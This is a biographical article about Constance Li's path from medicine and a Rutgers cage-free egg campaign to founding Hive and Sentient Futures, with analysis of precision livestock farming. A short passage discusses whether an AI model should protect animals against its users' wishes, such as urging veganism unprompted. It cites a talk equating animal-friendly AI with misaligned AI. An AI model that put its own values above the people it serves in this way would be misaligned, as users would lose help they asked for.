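# Constance Li: from medicine to founding Sentient Futures

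## Student campaigning, medical training and earning to give

Constance Li is an American physician and animal advocate who founded and directs Sentient Futures. According to the Foresight Institute's *Constance Li on How AI could impact trillions of animals*, the organization aims to ensure that AI and other new technologies benefit animals. She previously co-founded Hive, an online community for people who work on behalf of farmed animals.

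Some terms from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time, help explain her choices. The movement took shape around 2010 and has always had a strong interest in careers. Direct work means tackling a problem personally, for instance by running a campaign. Earning to give means taking well-paid work in order to donate a large part of the income, which pays other people to tackle the problem. Some direct work helps animals only indirectly, such as providing movement infrastructure (the forums, newsletters and introductions that many advocates share) or field-building (recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that a new area of work can grow).

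EA includes animals because of sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. If hens are sentient, their suffering matters, and farms hold billions of them. Over the years, Li has given three answers to how one person can best help such animals: donate, build infrastructure for other advocates, and build a field concerned with AI. Her first success, though, was a student campaign about eggs.

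### The Rutgers egg campaign

Until 2013 the dining halls at Rutgers, New Jersey's state university, bought eggs from hens in battery cages. Animal groups objected that these cages often gave a hen less room than a sheet of paper, too little to spread her wings or nest. A student group, Rutgers United for the Welfare of Animals (RUWA), wanted cage-free eggs instead. *How free are Rutgers' cage-free eggs?*, a report in the student newspaper, The Daily Targum, gives the fullest account of how the students succeeded and draws on interviews with Li and Joseph Charette, the executive director of dining services.

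RUWA members first approached Charette in the winter of 2010 and began to meet him regularly. Li was among those who talked to him. His difficulty was the extra cost, which he put at $225,000 for 2012. Meal plan prices would have to rise to cover it, and the university's Board of Governors had been trying to hold tuition flat, so he asked for proof that students would accept the increase.

The students collected signatures and got a question onto the student-government ballot. Everyone at Rutgers could vote on it, including students who had no meal plan, and it did not ask plan holders whether they would pay more. Li told the newspaper that the question failed for this reason. But a recent graduate said in New Jersey 101.5's *Rutgers Goes to “Cage-Free Eggs”* (2013) that 60 percent of voters approved it, and that the campaigners had to go back because the vote had not targeted the people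 who would pay. Li may have meant that the ballot failed to persuade the university. The flaw in the first vote and the remedy are the same in both accounts.

Charette suggested asking students in the dining halls, and RUWA did so the following year. Students heard about the hens' living conditions, then said whether they wanted the switch and how much more they would pay for it. Each voter also gave their name, the dining hall they used most and a university ID number, which the campaigners used to check that the voter had a meal plan.

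RUWA told students that the switch would cost about six cents a meal. Li recalled that students were willing to pay around 15 cents on average. Charette remembered a majority willing to pay 20 cents or more, which comes to at least $84 a year on a plan of 210 meals a semester. He told FoodService Director (*Rutgers Going Cage Free This Fall*, 2013) that almost all plan holders favored the change. New Jersey 101.5 reported that 99 percent of the plan holders who voted were in favor.

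These numbers probably overstate support for the switch. The campaigners ran the vote themselves and described the hens' lives before asking the question, and students said what they would pay without having to pay it. Still, the campaigners only had to show that six cents was tolerable, and the results cleared that bar by a wide margin.

RUWA worked out budgets for the meal plans with the Rutgers University Student Assembly, which also confirmed the survey results. The students then took their data to the Board, which approved the change in July 2013 along with that year's fee increases. Students on plans of 50 or 75 meals paid $10 more a year and those on plans of 110 or more paid $15, whether or not they ate eggs. For someone with 210 meals a semester, $15 is less than four cents a meal.

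The Daily Targum reported that the campaign took two years, while FoodService Director, New Jersey 101.5 and NBC Philadelphia reported three. Three is probably closer, since the first meeting was in the winter of 2010 and the vote was in July 2013, at least about two and a half years later. Li had graduated by the end but kept going to Board meetings.

It is less clear how much of the credit is hers. Hive's *Our People*, a page of staff and board biographies, says she led the campaign. The Daily Targum described her as one of the people who talked to Charette, and she mentioned the help of about 12 peers. These accounts are compatible, but the one that gives her the most credit comes from an organization she helped found.

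Li told the student newspaper that the switch would affect almost 10,000 lives, which is roughly right. NBC Philadelphia reported that the university bought more than a million eggs a year plus 150,000 pounds of liquid egg, or about 1.35 million more eggs at nine to the pound. The newspaper's reporters visited a supplying farm in central Pennsylvania, where a little over 9,000 hens laid about 7,700 eggs a day. At that rate, Rutgers would need about 7,500 hens.

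How much the hens gained is more debatable. Cage-free does not mean free-range. The birds on the Pennsylvania farm could walk around the barn, jump onto a platform and lay in nest boxes, but they did not go outside because foxes and hawks would have taken them. Even small cage-free farms tend to buy their hens from industrial hatcheries. Li spoke of relief from "the worst kind of suffering", which fairly describes leaving a battery cage but does not imply that the barn is a good place to live.

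Charette's cost figure and Li's hen count put the change at about $23 per hen per year, which students paid through their meal plans. About a dozen volunteers had redirected $225,000 a year without donating any of it. Some of that might have happened without them, since about 100 campuses, including Harvard and Princeton, had gone cage-free by then and Rutgers could well have followed later. Even allowing for that, the campaign achieved a great deal for the spare time students put into it. Its success is slightly at odds with the career plan Li adopted, which was to earn money and give it away.

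### Medical training and the telehealth company

The details of Li's medical career come from her own profiles and from Hive's biography of her, which is not really independent. *Dr. Constance Li, DO*, her profile on the doctor-booking site Zocdoc, has the fullest list. She earned a bachelor's degree from Rutgers and then a Doctor of Osteopathic Medicine (DO) degree from Rowan University, both in New Jersey. DOs have the same practice rights as MDs in the United States and are also trained in hands-on treatment of muscles and joints.

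She then completed a residency in physical medicine and rehabilitation at Thomas Jefferson University Hospital in Philadelphia. Doctors in this specialty, called physiatrists, help people regain movement and function after strokes, injuries and painful illnesses, mostly without surgery. Li also lists a residency in internal medicine at Einstein Healthcare Network, which may have been the year of general clinical training that American physiatrists normally do before they specialize. Zocdoc and Hive both list her as board-certified in physical medicine and rehabilitation.

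She kept organizing during her medical training. At medical school she started the Medical Vegetarian Society and won a grant to plant an organic garden at Rowan to give the community better access to healthy food. She also co-founded Northwest Philly Cat Trappers, a volunteer group that catches street cats, has them neutered and releases them, to shrink colonies without killing cats. Hive mentions both groups without dates or membership figures. Both look like ordinary local projects, and an effective altruist would probably point out that one egg barn holds more animals than a neighborhood has stray cats.

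Li's practice is called Just Your Doc. On Zocdoc, she says she wanted to make things simpler for patients after seeing people in trauma hospitals and rehabilitation centers who had often had bad experiences with the healthcare system. Hive describes the business as a telehealth company, meaning that it treats patients remotely, and says she set it up to earn money to give to work that reduces animal suffering. The two motives are compatible, and a page written for patients would be unlikely to mention the second. Neither profile gives a founding date. Li has also said that she built the company without outside investors, which is an advantage for someone earning to give because no investor has a claim on the profits.

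### The case for earning to give

The best-known defender of earning to give was William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2011. His argument starts by comparing donating to a charity with working for one. Suppose a physician can live on part of her income and give away $100,000 a year, and an animal charity pays its campaigners $50,000 each (both figures are invented for the example). Her donations would pay for two campaigners, while leaving medicine to join the charity would add only one.

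The comparison favors donating even more when one considers who would otherwise have held each job. If the physician takes a post at the charity, the charity loses the runner-up, who might have been nearly as good, so her contribution is only the difference between them. If she stays in medicine and donates, almost the whole donation is extra, because the doctor who would have had her place would most likely have spent the money on something else. Money is also easier to redirect than a career. A donor who learns that fish farming causes more suffering than she thought can change her giving the same day, whereas a campaigner who has spent ten years on egg companies would have to learn a new trade.

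For an advocate who is good at science, medicine is an obvious career for earning to give. It pays well and the work is secure, but the training is slow. A physiatrist in the United States usually spends four years in medical school and four in residency before earning a full salary, and many finish with large debts, though Li's four-year merit scholarship from Rowan must have helped. An animal advocate who takes this route gives up most of a decade of campaigning to donate later, and has to trust that she will still want to.

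A deeper problem with the runner-up argument is that it assumes somebody else would fill the job. When an organization does not exist yet, there may be no runner-up. The egg campaign also shows that a campaigner can be worth far more than their salary. Nobody could have hired a dozen people for a few years and been confident of moving $225,000 a year. By 2015 MacAskill himself wrote that only a small proportion of people should plan to earn to give for the long term, as parts of the movement were now shorter of able staff than of money.

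### Why Li moved on

In her current biography on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, Li writes that she discovered EA nearly a decade after she began to care about animals, and chose medicine and earning to give as a result. When she had to decide where to donate, she writes, she was "quite shocked" by the limitations of the existing organizations and communities where EA and animal advocacy overlap. So she switched to what she calls meta-work, which helps other advocates do their work, and co-founded Hive.

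Defenders of earning to give tend to take for granted that there is something good to fund. A donor who thinks the available charities are weak has less reason to maximize her income. But Li does not spell out the limitations there, and the strength of her reason for changing careers depends on what they were. If she simply found it hard to choose among charities, she could have left the choice to specialists instead. Animal Charity Evaluators, a nonprofit that researches animal charities, publishes recommendations for donors, who can also give to funds whose managers choose the recipients. Her reason is much stronger if she wanted something that no existing group offered, such as a place where advocates could find one another. A donor would then have needed a founder to fund, and Li had already spent years starting groups.

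An older version of the biography doesn't mention a shock or a career switch. In it, Li wrote that she owned a health services business and donated her time and money to direct work in animal advocacy, and she told readers to look for her in Hive's Slack community. Hive already had its present name by then, so she had helped to found it and still owned the business. She evidently pursued both careers for a while, although the newer version reads as though one ended and the other began.

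Neither version includes how much she earned or gave, or to whom, so there is no way to compare the effects of her donations with those of her time. The older wording suggests that, besides funding donations, owning a practice may have given Li more control over her hours than a hospital job would have, and she was spending some of those hours on helping animals.

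## Co-founding Impactful Animal Advocacy, later Hive

Li spent many of those hours on Hive, which was called Impactful Animal Advocacy until 2024. Hive calls her a co-founder, but two other people had started the project before she took that title.

### Who started what

The project began as a newsletter by Sofia Balderson, who had worked for the vegan campaign group Veganuary. She had spent years sending friends links to jobs, funding and research. She explained in *Starting and running your own mini projects* (2023) that a newsletter would save her time and reach advocates outside the closed groups where the best opportunities appeared.

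Hive dates the newsletter to May 2022. *Writing about my job* (Balderson, 2023) gives June, probably because Balderson announced the newsletter on the EA Forum on June 15. The first edition was already out by then. Balderson was working alone and without funding.

Cameron King, a co-founder of the charity Animal Advocacy Africa, joined her after they talked at a retreat. They set up a space on Slack, a chat program that sorts conversations by topic. Hive's biographies date the space to February 2023, but Impactful Animal Advocacy's 2023 review dates it to January. They may have created it in January and opened it the next month, which would explain why Balderson and Cameron.K (2023) mentioned discussions already under way when they invited newcomers on February 20 in *Join a new slack for animal advocacy*.

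Li joined Impactful Animal Advocacy as an ordinary member. Balderson told the story in *Sofia Balderson on how rejection can help you grow as an advocate*, a May 2024 episode of the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp. Li was earning to give at the time and was so active on the Slack that the founders asked her to volunteer. When she learned that they needed money, she offered seed funding, and they later offered her a co-founder role. Balderson said she would never have left her job without that money.

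Li was first a strategic advisor, then became co-founder when King stepped down to concentrate on Animal Advocacy Africa. Hive dates this to August 2023, which fits the 2023 review and Balderson's account of going full-time that month. Li therefore took the title about 15 months after the first newsletter and six months after the Slack opened.

Her first big contribution was therefore a donation. Balderson had struggled to interest other funders, so the money probably made more difference than a gift to an established charity would have. The amount is uncertain, but Impactful Animal Advocacy raised about $56,500 in 2023, including $26,000 from one unnamed private donor who may have been Li.

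### The case for movement infrastructure

On November 21, 2023, Li and Balderson (2023) asked EA Forum readers for money in *Impactful Animal Advocacy*. They argued that advocates lose time and opportunities because they don't know about one another. Two groups may start the same project, or a charity may never hear of the best candidate for a job. Advocates who can't get a visa or afford a flight also miss the contacts that others make at conferences. An online community could help with all of these problems.

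The Slack had over 1,500 members, the newsletter had over 1,100 subscribers, and the team had made more than 100 introductions since August. It was spending $5,500 a month and had enough money left for about five months.

The best example of an introduction involved The Mission Motor, a charity that trains animal groups to monitor and evaluate their own work. Nicoll Peracha was looking for a co-founder, and Balderson encouraged her to advertise on the Slack. That summer, Li met Blake Hannagan at an effective altruism picnic. (Balderson later said it was in San Francisco, but the earlier appeal, which Li co-wrote, gives New York.) Hannagan knew a lot about evaluation but had just started a job in climate. A month later, Li saw the opening on the Slack and encouraged him to apply. He got the post.

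This took Li very little time, and it avoids the runner-up problem. Balderson said on the podcast that Peracha had no other candidate who would have fitted as well. Hannagan wasn't looking for a job, so he might never have seen the advertisement.

The introduction helps animals only if Hannagan makes The Mission Motor better, its training improves other charities, and those charities do more for animals as a result. Any of these steps could fail. The founders also picked this story because it went well, so it is weak evidence of how a typical introduction turns out.

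### Measuring the results

Vaidehi Agarwalla, a forum user, replied to the appeal the same day. She asked what had come of the 100 introductions, whether the team had surveyed its users and how it chose between projects. (She also asked what the AI work would do for animals.)

Balderson answered that the team followed up after three months, so it didn't yet know how most of the 100 introductions had turned out. Only some of those it had checked had led to something. Donors therefore had to take most of the results on trust. The team had interviewed 35 members but had not yet run an extensive survey. It scored possible projects on potential impact, cost, feasibility, neglectedness and scalability.

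The count is also a bit uncertain. The 2023 review lists only 61 logged introductions from August to December, plus 36 cases in which the team gave someone a resource or tool. The appeal may have counted both, for a total of 97, though the team also thought it had made many introductions without logging them. Hive's *2023 Highlights and Insights*, a shorter version of the review, gives a figure of "more than 120 advocates", which is consistent with 61 introductions of two people each.

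The survey followed in early 2024 and drew 135 valid responses, from about 5 percent of the community. Of the respondents, 77 percent had made a valuable connection and 12 people had started a new job. According to the review, engaged members were more likely to respond, and nobody could know what would have happened without the organization. Respondents were fairly neutral on whether the programs saved them time, although the project began partly to do so. Several felt overwhelmed by the amount of content. The review also contains a mistake in its figures for new projects, since the summary lists five respondents who started one through any of the programs, while the Slack section lists nine who did so through Slack alone.

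On Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, commenter Vasco Grilo suggested a way to estimate the dollar value of such outcomes. His example used 26 new jobs at $30,000 a year, 11 volunteer or training placements (with every three counted as one job) and 12 grants of $10,000, together worth about $1.01 million. He then supposed that Hive's help had made all this happen a year sooner and 10 percent more cost-effective than the alternative, for a benefit of $101,000.

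Balderson put the cost of the surveyed outcomes at $58,000, so on these assumptions Hive was worth funding. But the 10 percent is a guess, and at 5 percent the benefit would fall to about $50,000, less than the cost. Using the 2023 review's counts of 12 jobs, five placements and three people who received funding, Grilo's formula gives only $44,000. That is probably too low, because it leaves out everyone who didn't answer the survey. Hive's own estimate was about three times Grilo's. The estimates therefore range from $44,000 to around $300,000, and the data don't show whether the introductions were worth their cost.

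Hive has since relied more on a running count of "High Impact Outcomes". Xia and Balderson (2024), in *Hive*, defined these as job and volunteer placements, new projects and funding that advocates credited to Hive. In November 2025 Hive reported 77 for the year so far, against more than 70 in 2024. But 26 of the 77 were referrals to training and mentorship programs, which the earlier definition did not include, and without them the total is 51. Hive also said it put less effort into evaluation that year to leave more time for the work itself.

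### The cost of Li's unpaid work

Balderson said on Manifund that the $58,000 was low partly because Li worked full-time without pay, and that the team had been more frugal than it could sustain. She estimated that Hive was only 35 to 50 percent as cost-effective in 2024.

Hive's 2024 budget was $240,000. It had the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff but paid only 3.5, because Li was still volunteering. On December 6, 2024, Moritz Stumpe of Animal Advocacy Africa asked how Hive's cost-effectiveness estimates treated her work. Leaving it out would understate the cost of past results and mislead new donors, because their money could not secure another full-time volunteer like her.

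Four days later, Hive conceded that its estimates had not explicitly accounted for her work and said no funder had raised the issue. It expected to support 4.5 full-time staff in 2025 on about $260,000, only $20,000 more than in 2024. If so, the distortion in its estimates may have been modest by then, though Hive had also changed its staffing and salaries, and a new hire would not bring Li's contacts.

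The distortion may have been much larger at the start. The 2023 appeal asked for at least $64,000 in additional funding for 2024, when Hive planned to have one full-time employee and one full-time volunteer. Hive intended to pay an average salary of $60,000. If the volunteer's work is valued at that salary, the true cost is about $124,000, nearly double. If the year's work produced 50 useful introductions (an invented number), each would cost about $2,500 instead of $1,300.

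Even $124,000 may be too low. The $60,000 is roughly the cost of replacing Li, but she gave up the chance to earn more from her telehealth company and donate the money. For a physician, that could easily exceed a charity salary.

This doesn't make her volunteering a bad use of her time, because free labor let a small organization survive long enough to win larger grants, including its first from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of animal charities, in January 2024. But relying on free labor does mean that donors should not expect the next $64,000 to go as far as the first.

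### The new name

Impactful Animal Advocacy became Hive on May 7, 2024. Balderson, Li and AllisonA (2024) explained in *Introducing Hive* that people found the old name too long, hard to remember and hard to recognize as an acronym. One commenter said they had tried to recommend the group to a friend the night before but couldn't remember its name. The team also wanted other advocates to be able to call their work "impactful animal advocacy" without seeming to borrow an organization's name. The name Hive suggested collaboration and kept a slight reference to animals.

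The 2023 appeal had also mentioned Li and Balderson's worry that the name sounded too much like effective altruism, which has a stigma among some animal advocates, and that this was putting off potential collaborators. The announcement left this out, but it may well have played a part.

### Two descriptions of Li

Hive has described Li's background in two different ways. In the 2023 appeal, it credited her with connections from "over two decades of involvement in the animal advocacy movement". In a later article about how its community turns ideas into projects, it said that she was "new to the movement and outside key networks" and that Hive gave her a platform, a strategic role and fiscal sponsorship. Under fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and manages money for a project that has no legal body of its own.

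Taken literally, these two statements can't both be true. They are easier to reconcile if "movement" means animal advocacy in general in the first and its professional, EA-influenced part in the second. Li had campaigned at Rutgers and organized volunteers in Philadelphia, but she came to effective altruism much later. She could have known many local activists without knowing the people who ran and funded international charities.

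That doesn't fully justify either description. The Rutgers campaign began in 2010, which accounts for about 13 of the 20-odd years. Hive's current biography describes the two decades as "entrepreneurial experience" instead, so the appeal may have been loosely worded. If she was an outsider when she joined the Slack, she no longer was by November 2023, when she sat on the board of Animal Advocacy Africa, King's charity, and was a mentor at Magnify Mentoring. Each description also suited its purpose, since a well-connected founder strengthens a funding appeal and a newcomer whom Hive helped strengthens an article about its influence.

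### From staff to the board

Li stopped working on Hive's day-to-day operations in 2024 to concentrate on AI for Animals, a project that had begun inside Hive. Xia and Balderson announced this in a footnote on November 13 but did not say exactly when she had stopped. Her departure tested a weakness identified in the 2023 review: the introductions relied on the co-founders' personal networks and would be harder to sustain if the leadership changed.

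She kept a formal role at Hive as board secretary. It is unclear when she joined the board, but she may have been on it by November 2024, because Hive had its own nonprofit corporation by then and American nonprofits of that kind need a board. Hive's website still listed her as secretary in February 2026, with King as president and Balderson as treasurer. The page was at least partly out of date, because her entry still called her other organization AI for Animals, a name it had dropped in 2025.

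## From AI for Animals to Sentient Futures

AI for Animals, the project that drew Li away from Hive's daily work, began with a question on Hive's Slack. Balderson asked how AI development would affect animals, for better or worse, and Li spent two hours reading about it. Hive tells this story to show how its community turns ideas into organizations, so it may overstate the importance of one message. AI for Animals described itself more modestly as a side project that started in 2023.

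The philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation*, was already working on this question with Tse Yip Fai. In UnchainedTV's *AI & Animals* (2026), Singer called Tse one of the very first people to notice that AI would affect animals. Li's main contribution was to organize the people who were interested.

Many of them met at a Princeton conference in October 2023 and were invited to the AI Coalition, a private channel on Hive's Slack. Li (2024) reported in *AI, Animals, and Digital Minds 2024 Retrospective* that by June 2024 the channel was public, the coalition met monthly and 232 people had signed up for a newsletter. Li was also raising money for a full-time post. She was $48,000 short, or 46 percent of the total, which implies a budget of about $104,000. Hive was the project's fiscal sponsor.

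The project separated from Hive in 2025. Balderson (2026), in *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, writes that it became an independent legal entity about a year and a half after it began as a Hive program. The split took much more time and work than either team expected, but left both with more clarity and autonomy. Li commented on a draft, so both sides probably accept this account.

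### Why AI might matter to animals

Li has written that the future depends a lot on how much control AI systems end up with, what values they have, and which humans, if any, hold power. If AI comes to make most decisions, its attitude to animals could matter more than most people's.

She gave UnchainedTV the example of self-driving cars. Nobody can teach every human driver to avoid small animals, but a company could teach one algorithm to do it, and every car using that algorithm would then behave differently. A bad algorithm is likewise worse than a bad driver because it affects many cars. Li has also suggested that the safety rules for such cars cover animals, though she says other effective altruists seem to dislike the idea because they expect it to achieve little.

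Language models raise a similar problem. Singer described a test in which a model suggested walks and games when people asked what they could do with a dog, but gave recipes when they asked about a chicken. He thought that Claude, Anthropic's model, had since improved. Li was more worried about models that do whatever the user wants. If the owner of a factory farm tells such a model to maximize profit, it will do so at the animals' expense. She also suspected that models with weaker reasoning show less concern for animals, but stressed that nobody yet knew which features of a model affect this.

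Most users eat meat, so a model that protects animals against its user's wishes has a drawback. Bob Fischer, a speaker at Li's 2024 conference, called his talk "Animal Friendly AI = Misaligned AI". Li told UnchainedTV that people might abandon a model that answered a question about making a leather handbag by advising them to go vegan. She preferred to look for cases in which a model recommends harming animals and report them to the company, and said it would take a lot before she recommended protests. This approach is cautious and mostly doesn't challenge the ordinary use of animals for food and leather.

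### Precision livestock farming

Li's argument is most concrete when applied to farms. Precision livestock farming (PLF) uses sensors, cameras and software to monitor and manage farmed animals. A collar can record how long a cow eats and rests, a microphone can pick up coughing, and a camera can recognize a pig's face or spot a lame cow. Software then searches the data for patterns and either alerts the farmer or adjusts something itself, such as the amount of feed.

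Li distinguishes between efficiency and welfare, with health as a middle ground. Efficiency means producing more meat, milk or eggs for the money, while welfare concerns how the animal experiences its life. Health matters to both because a sick pig suffers and costs the farmer money, so a system that detects illness early can help both the pig and the farmer. But a healthy hen can still be miserable in a crowded barn, and better disease control may allow a farmer to crowd the barn further.

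In March 2024 Li attended the Animal AgTech Innovation Summit, an industry conference, expecting to find a thriving business. Her essay *The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture* describes a struggling one. Investors there said venture capital for agricultural technology had fallen from over $50 billion in 2021 to $15 billion in 2023. A pork producer told her he was losing $40 on every pig. Equipment had to survive harsh conditions in the barn, and many farms had not yet digitized their records.

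From an advocate's point of view, the economics of monitoring also favored the wrong species. Cows and pigs are worth enough to justify expensive individual monitoring, but chickens and fish, the great majority of farmed animals, usually aren't. Government payments for flocks lost to bird flu further weakened the incentive to detect disease in chickens early.

Li still expected the technology to spread, because these barriers matter least to the large producers that dominate American farming. She has compared two scenarios: if the industry moves first, it can build systems around profit and will then have money and habits to defend, but if animal advocates do, they have a chance to get welfare measures into the equipment and the rules while both are still easy to change. Li told UnchainedTV that the window for acting was very small, though she admitted, "I don't have a great idea of what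 to do", beyond paying attention to the new systems.

She later made a more specific proposal about subsidies. On April 30, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill, H.R. 7567, that would let the government pay up to 90 percent of the cost of precision agriculture technology through an existing conservation program, up from the usual limit of 75 percent. For a $100,000 system, the farmer's share would fall from $25,000 to $10,000. The bill would also create loans of up to $500,000 per farmer for equipment, software and internet connections.

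Li pointed out that the 75 percent subsidy had existed for years, covered chickens, pigs, cows and farmed fish, and was unknown to most advocates. She wanted a group to help the more welfare-minded equipment companies coordinate and outcompete their rivals. After the House vote, the Senate still had to act before the higher rate could become law. The provision Li quoted covers technology bought "for the purpose of implementing conservation practices", so a camera that only detects whether a pig is in pain might not qualify.

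### The objection that monitoring helps the industry

The main objection to Li's approach is that subsidizing monitoring also subsidizes factory farms. The fullest version is in *Animal advocates should campaign to restrict AI precision*, an essay inspired by her London conference. The author is apparently Zach Brown, an economics research assistant at MIT. Li mentions Brown's blog post on the subject in her report on the conference, and she commented on a draft of the essay.

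The essay separates PLF's effect on each animal from its effect on all animals together. PLF could improve an animal's life by catching disease or worsen it by allowing more crowding, and the author considers the net effect highly uncertain. The effect on the number of animals farmed is easier to predict. Farmers buy the equipment mainly to cut costs, and feed alone makes up 60 to 70 percent of the cost of many livestock operations. If each animal becomes cheaper to raise, farms will probably raise more of them.

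Suppose a system reduces each animal's suffering by 5 percent but leads farms to keep 10 percent more animals (both figures are invented). Total suffering would rise by 4.5 percent. Suffering per animal would have to fall by more than 9 percent for the total to go down.

The author therefore favors restrictions, perhaps even a blanket ban on PLF in factory farms. If a ban failed, advocates could still promote good uses later, but removing equipment that farms have already paid for would be much harder. The author also warns that talk of welfare could give the industry political cover.

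Li answers that PLF is coming anyway, so advocates should influence what it measures. Welfare labels usually certify inputs, such as the absence of cages or access to a yard, but sensors could check outcomes, such as whether the hens go outside. Certifiers, retailers and regulators could then reward farms for results. Walmart already requires its fresh pork suppliers to have video monitoring on sow farms, and Li thinks software could analyze such footage more reliably than occasional auditors. In the Netherlands, the pork producer Vion gave slaughterhouse footage to a project called AI4Animals, which built a system to flag problems such as pigs still conscious after stunning.

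Her best example of outside pressure comes from British dairy farming. In 2021 Red Tractor, a certification scheme that covers 95 percent of British milk, barred farms from routinely killing male calves. A venture capitalist told Li that sales then rose sharply for sexed semen, which farmers use to get mostly female calves. Sexed semen had been on sale since the 1990s, so the rise supports her view that a certifier can change how farms use technology. But sexed semen isn't a monitoring system, and a dairy farmer has little use for male calves anyway. It would be harder to persuade a chicken producer to act on data showing that the barn is too crowded.

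Li's own findings raise two more problems for her answer. First, many farmers don't want outsiders to see inside their barns, so equipment makers promise not to share data without the farmer's permission. Outcome labels would require farms to give up some of that secrecy. Second, if investors are leaving and farmers can't afford the equipment, its spread may be slower and less certain than she suggests. In that case, a 90 percent subsidy or help from advocates could lead to adoption that would not otherwise happen. Li has gone beyond preparing for PLF by writing a guide that encouraged on-farm monitoring as groundwork for AI welfare measures.

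Yet one of her observations weakens the case for a ban. If PLF mostly makes beef, milk and pork cheaper, some shoppers may buy them instead of chicken, and it takes far fewer cows than chickens to produce the same amount of meat. The essay discusses such shifts but argues that they probably wouldn't outweigh a general fall in costs. Nobody in this exchange has good estimates of those costs by species, so the effect on the number of animals farmed remains a prediction, although a reasonable one.

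The disagreement has since spread beyond Li. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports critics' fears that technology for detecting pain will support factory farming more than improve it. A pseudonymous writer, Collectively Gary (2026), in *Factory Farming 2.0*, attacks Frontier Husbandry, an animal charity that was hiring staff to run a commercial chicken farm, arguing that donors would pay for experiments too risky for the industry to fund itself. This would help the industry much more directly than anything Li proposes, but the economic worry is the same.

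### The first three conferences

Much of this debate took place at conferences. Peter Singer, Tse Yip Fai, Leonie Bossert and Thilo Hagendorff organized the first, at Princeton in October 2023. Li, who was not an organizer, later counted it as the start of her own series. She learned through the AI Coalition that Singer was retiring from Princeton and that none of the four planned another conference. She got permission to hold a second one, and also got Singer's endorsement. Nobody else was going to do it, so she had good reason to think her work would make a difference.

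The second conference, AI, Animals, and Digital Minds, began in London on June 3, 2024, the day after a large effective altruism conference there. Between 50 and 60 people came to the London School of Economics, 10 to 15 watched from another venue, and 50 to 70 joined online. About 40 stayed for a two-day unconference, a meeting where attendees propose and run the sessions. Some participants were already exhausted from the previous event, and there were too few seats.

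Li reported at least two conversations about funding, one of which led to $45,000 for a project. A data scientist also began working with the philosopher Jonathan Birch on a survey of animal welfare researchers. But participants who saw themselves mainly as advocates complained that they had no practical next steps.

The third conference was much bigger. The core organizers, Li, Sankalpa Ghose and Santeri Tani, were all volunteers. They held it at the University of California, Berkeley, on March 1 and 2, 2025. This time they left a week between the effective altruism conference and their own, and filled that week with smaller events. In *AI for Animals 2025 Bay Area Retrospective*, Li (2025) reported nearly 550 participants, about 250 of them in person. The speakers included Singer and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, and the program ranged from shrimp farming to AI welfare.

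Berkeley cost about $74,000, or $296 per in-person attendee. Registration fees brought in about $23,000, reducing the net cost to $204 each. London had cost about $6,000 for roughly 60 people, or $100 each. London lasted three days and Berkeley two, so the difference is larger per day, at about $33 per person in London and $148 at Berkeley.

The extra money paid for a proper venue, more meals, some contractors, an app for arranging meetings, and housing for about 50 people instead of 10. Li credits the shared housing with at least one promising project on invertebrate welfare. As with Hive's early budgets, neither total includes the organizers' unpaid work.

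The Berkeley feedback survey received 85 replies, mostly from in-person attendees. On average, respondents reported making seven new connections, three of which might speed up their work, for instance by leading to a job or a joint project. At most about a third of in-person attendees replied, and people who enjoyed a conference are probably more likely to answer a survey about it.

On the cautious assumption that everyone else made no useful connections, the average would be about one potentially useful connection per in-person attendee, which is still respectable for a two-day event. But respondents were guessing about the future, and two people who met could both have counted the same connection. The survey is decent evidence that people met, but not that they went on to do anything for animals, or that $74,000 spent on a conference did more than it would have done elsewhere.

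### The new name and digital minds

AI for Animals became Sentient Futures in 2025, after the Berkeley conference. Li explained on the EA Forum that the new name better reflected the goal of making the future go well for all sentient beings, and that it avoided committing the organization to one theory of how to achieve that goal.

The first reason for the new name was partly that the organization's work already extended beyond animals. The London conference had included digital minds (artificial systems that might be sentient now or in the future), and the newsletter had a section on them. The earlier mission statement mentioned only animals, while Sentient Futures now speaks of "all sentient beings". Around the time of the conference, Li also suggested that the EA Forum hold a debate on whether people have a moral obligation to develop protections for digital minds.

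In her biography, Li describes the change as widening her moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person takes into account. She writes that after co-founding Hive she came to include all kinds of nonhumans, artificial minds among them, but she doesn't explain there what persuaded her. The usual argument is that if hens matter because they can suffer, a machine that could suffer would matter too, whatever it was made of. This doesn't show that any machine can suffer, or settle how much attention an animal organization should give to the possibility.

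Some participants in London had doubts about keeping the two subjects together. Both communities were small and could share people and money, but a combined group might lose focus and put off people who cared about only one subject. The essay on restricting PLF prompted a similar disagreement. One commenter argued that AIs would probably far outnumber animals and could be harmed on a larger scale. The author replied, without much certainty, that AIs were unlikely to both outnumber sentient animals and have a high chance of suffering.

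The second reason for the new name makes sense for a young field. "AI for Animals" suggests using AI to help animals, but Li was also concerned about how AI might harm them and what AI itself might experience. A looser name left room to drop a strategy that failed. It also made the organization harder to assess, because donors have less to check its results against if they don't know how its work is supposed to help.

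## Sentient Futures today and the dispute over field-building

As executive director of Sentient Futures, Li mostly helps other people start projects. In June 2026 the organization was running an online course on AI and animals, a project incubator, a residency in San Francisco, conferences, a Slack community and a monthly newsletter. It also does some research. That spring, a stranger on the EA Forum asked Li how any of this helps animals.

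### Programs, staff and funders

The course puts interested people into discussion groups, while the incubator expects them to produce something. Sentient Futures scheduled the first incubator for mid-February to late April 2026. Fellows had eight weeks to work with one of 39 mentors, either on the mentor's project or on one of their own. The program for the online *Project Incubator Showcase, Day 2* on May 7 listed 20 projects on AI and animals, including Oliver Tullio's attempt to measure language models' true convictions about animal welfare. Another day covered digital minds and the longer-term future.

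The residency brings people to San Francisco for two weeks to six months. Sentient Futures offers them housing, a desk, weekday lunches, stipends for those who need them, and introductions to AI companies and funders. The first resident started on April 1, 2026, and a summer group was due in mid-June. Li also rented an office for $3,200 a month at Mox, a shared workspace in the city. She reported that several visitors had since become members there.

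Several people work with Li. AI for Animals' 2025 team page, *About us*, lists Chloe Jefferson for operations and communications, Max Taylor for the newsletter, Alistair Stewart for events in Britain, Arturs Kanepajs for benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) and Emma Moore for social media. Foresight Institute's page *Sam Chapman* describes Chapman, a former British government economist, as community lead. Jonah Woodward has written up and announced conferences, and Allen Lu and Aidan Kankyoku have leading roles in the residency.

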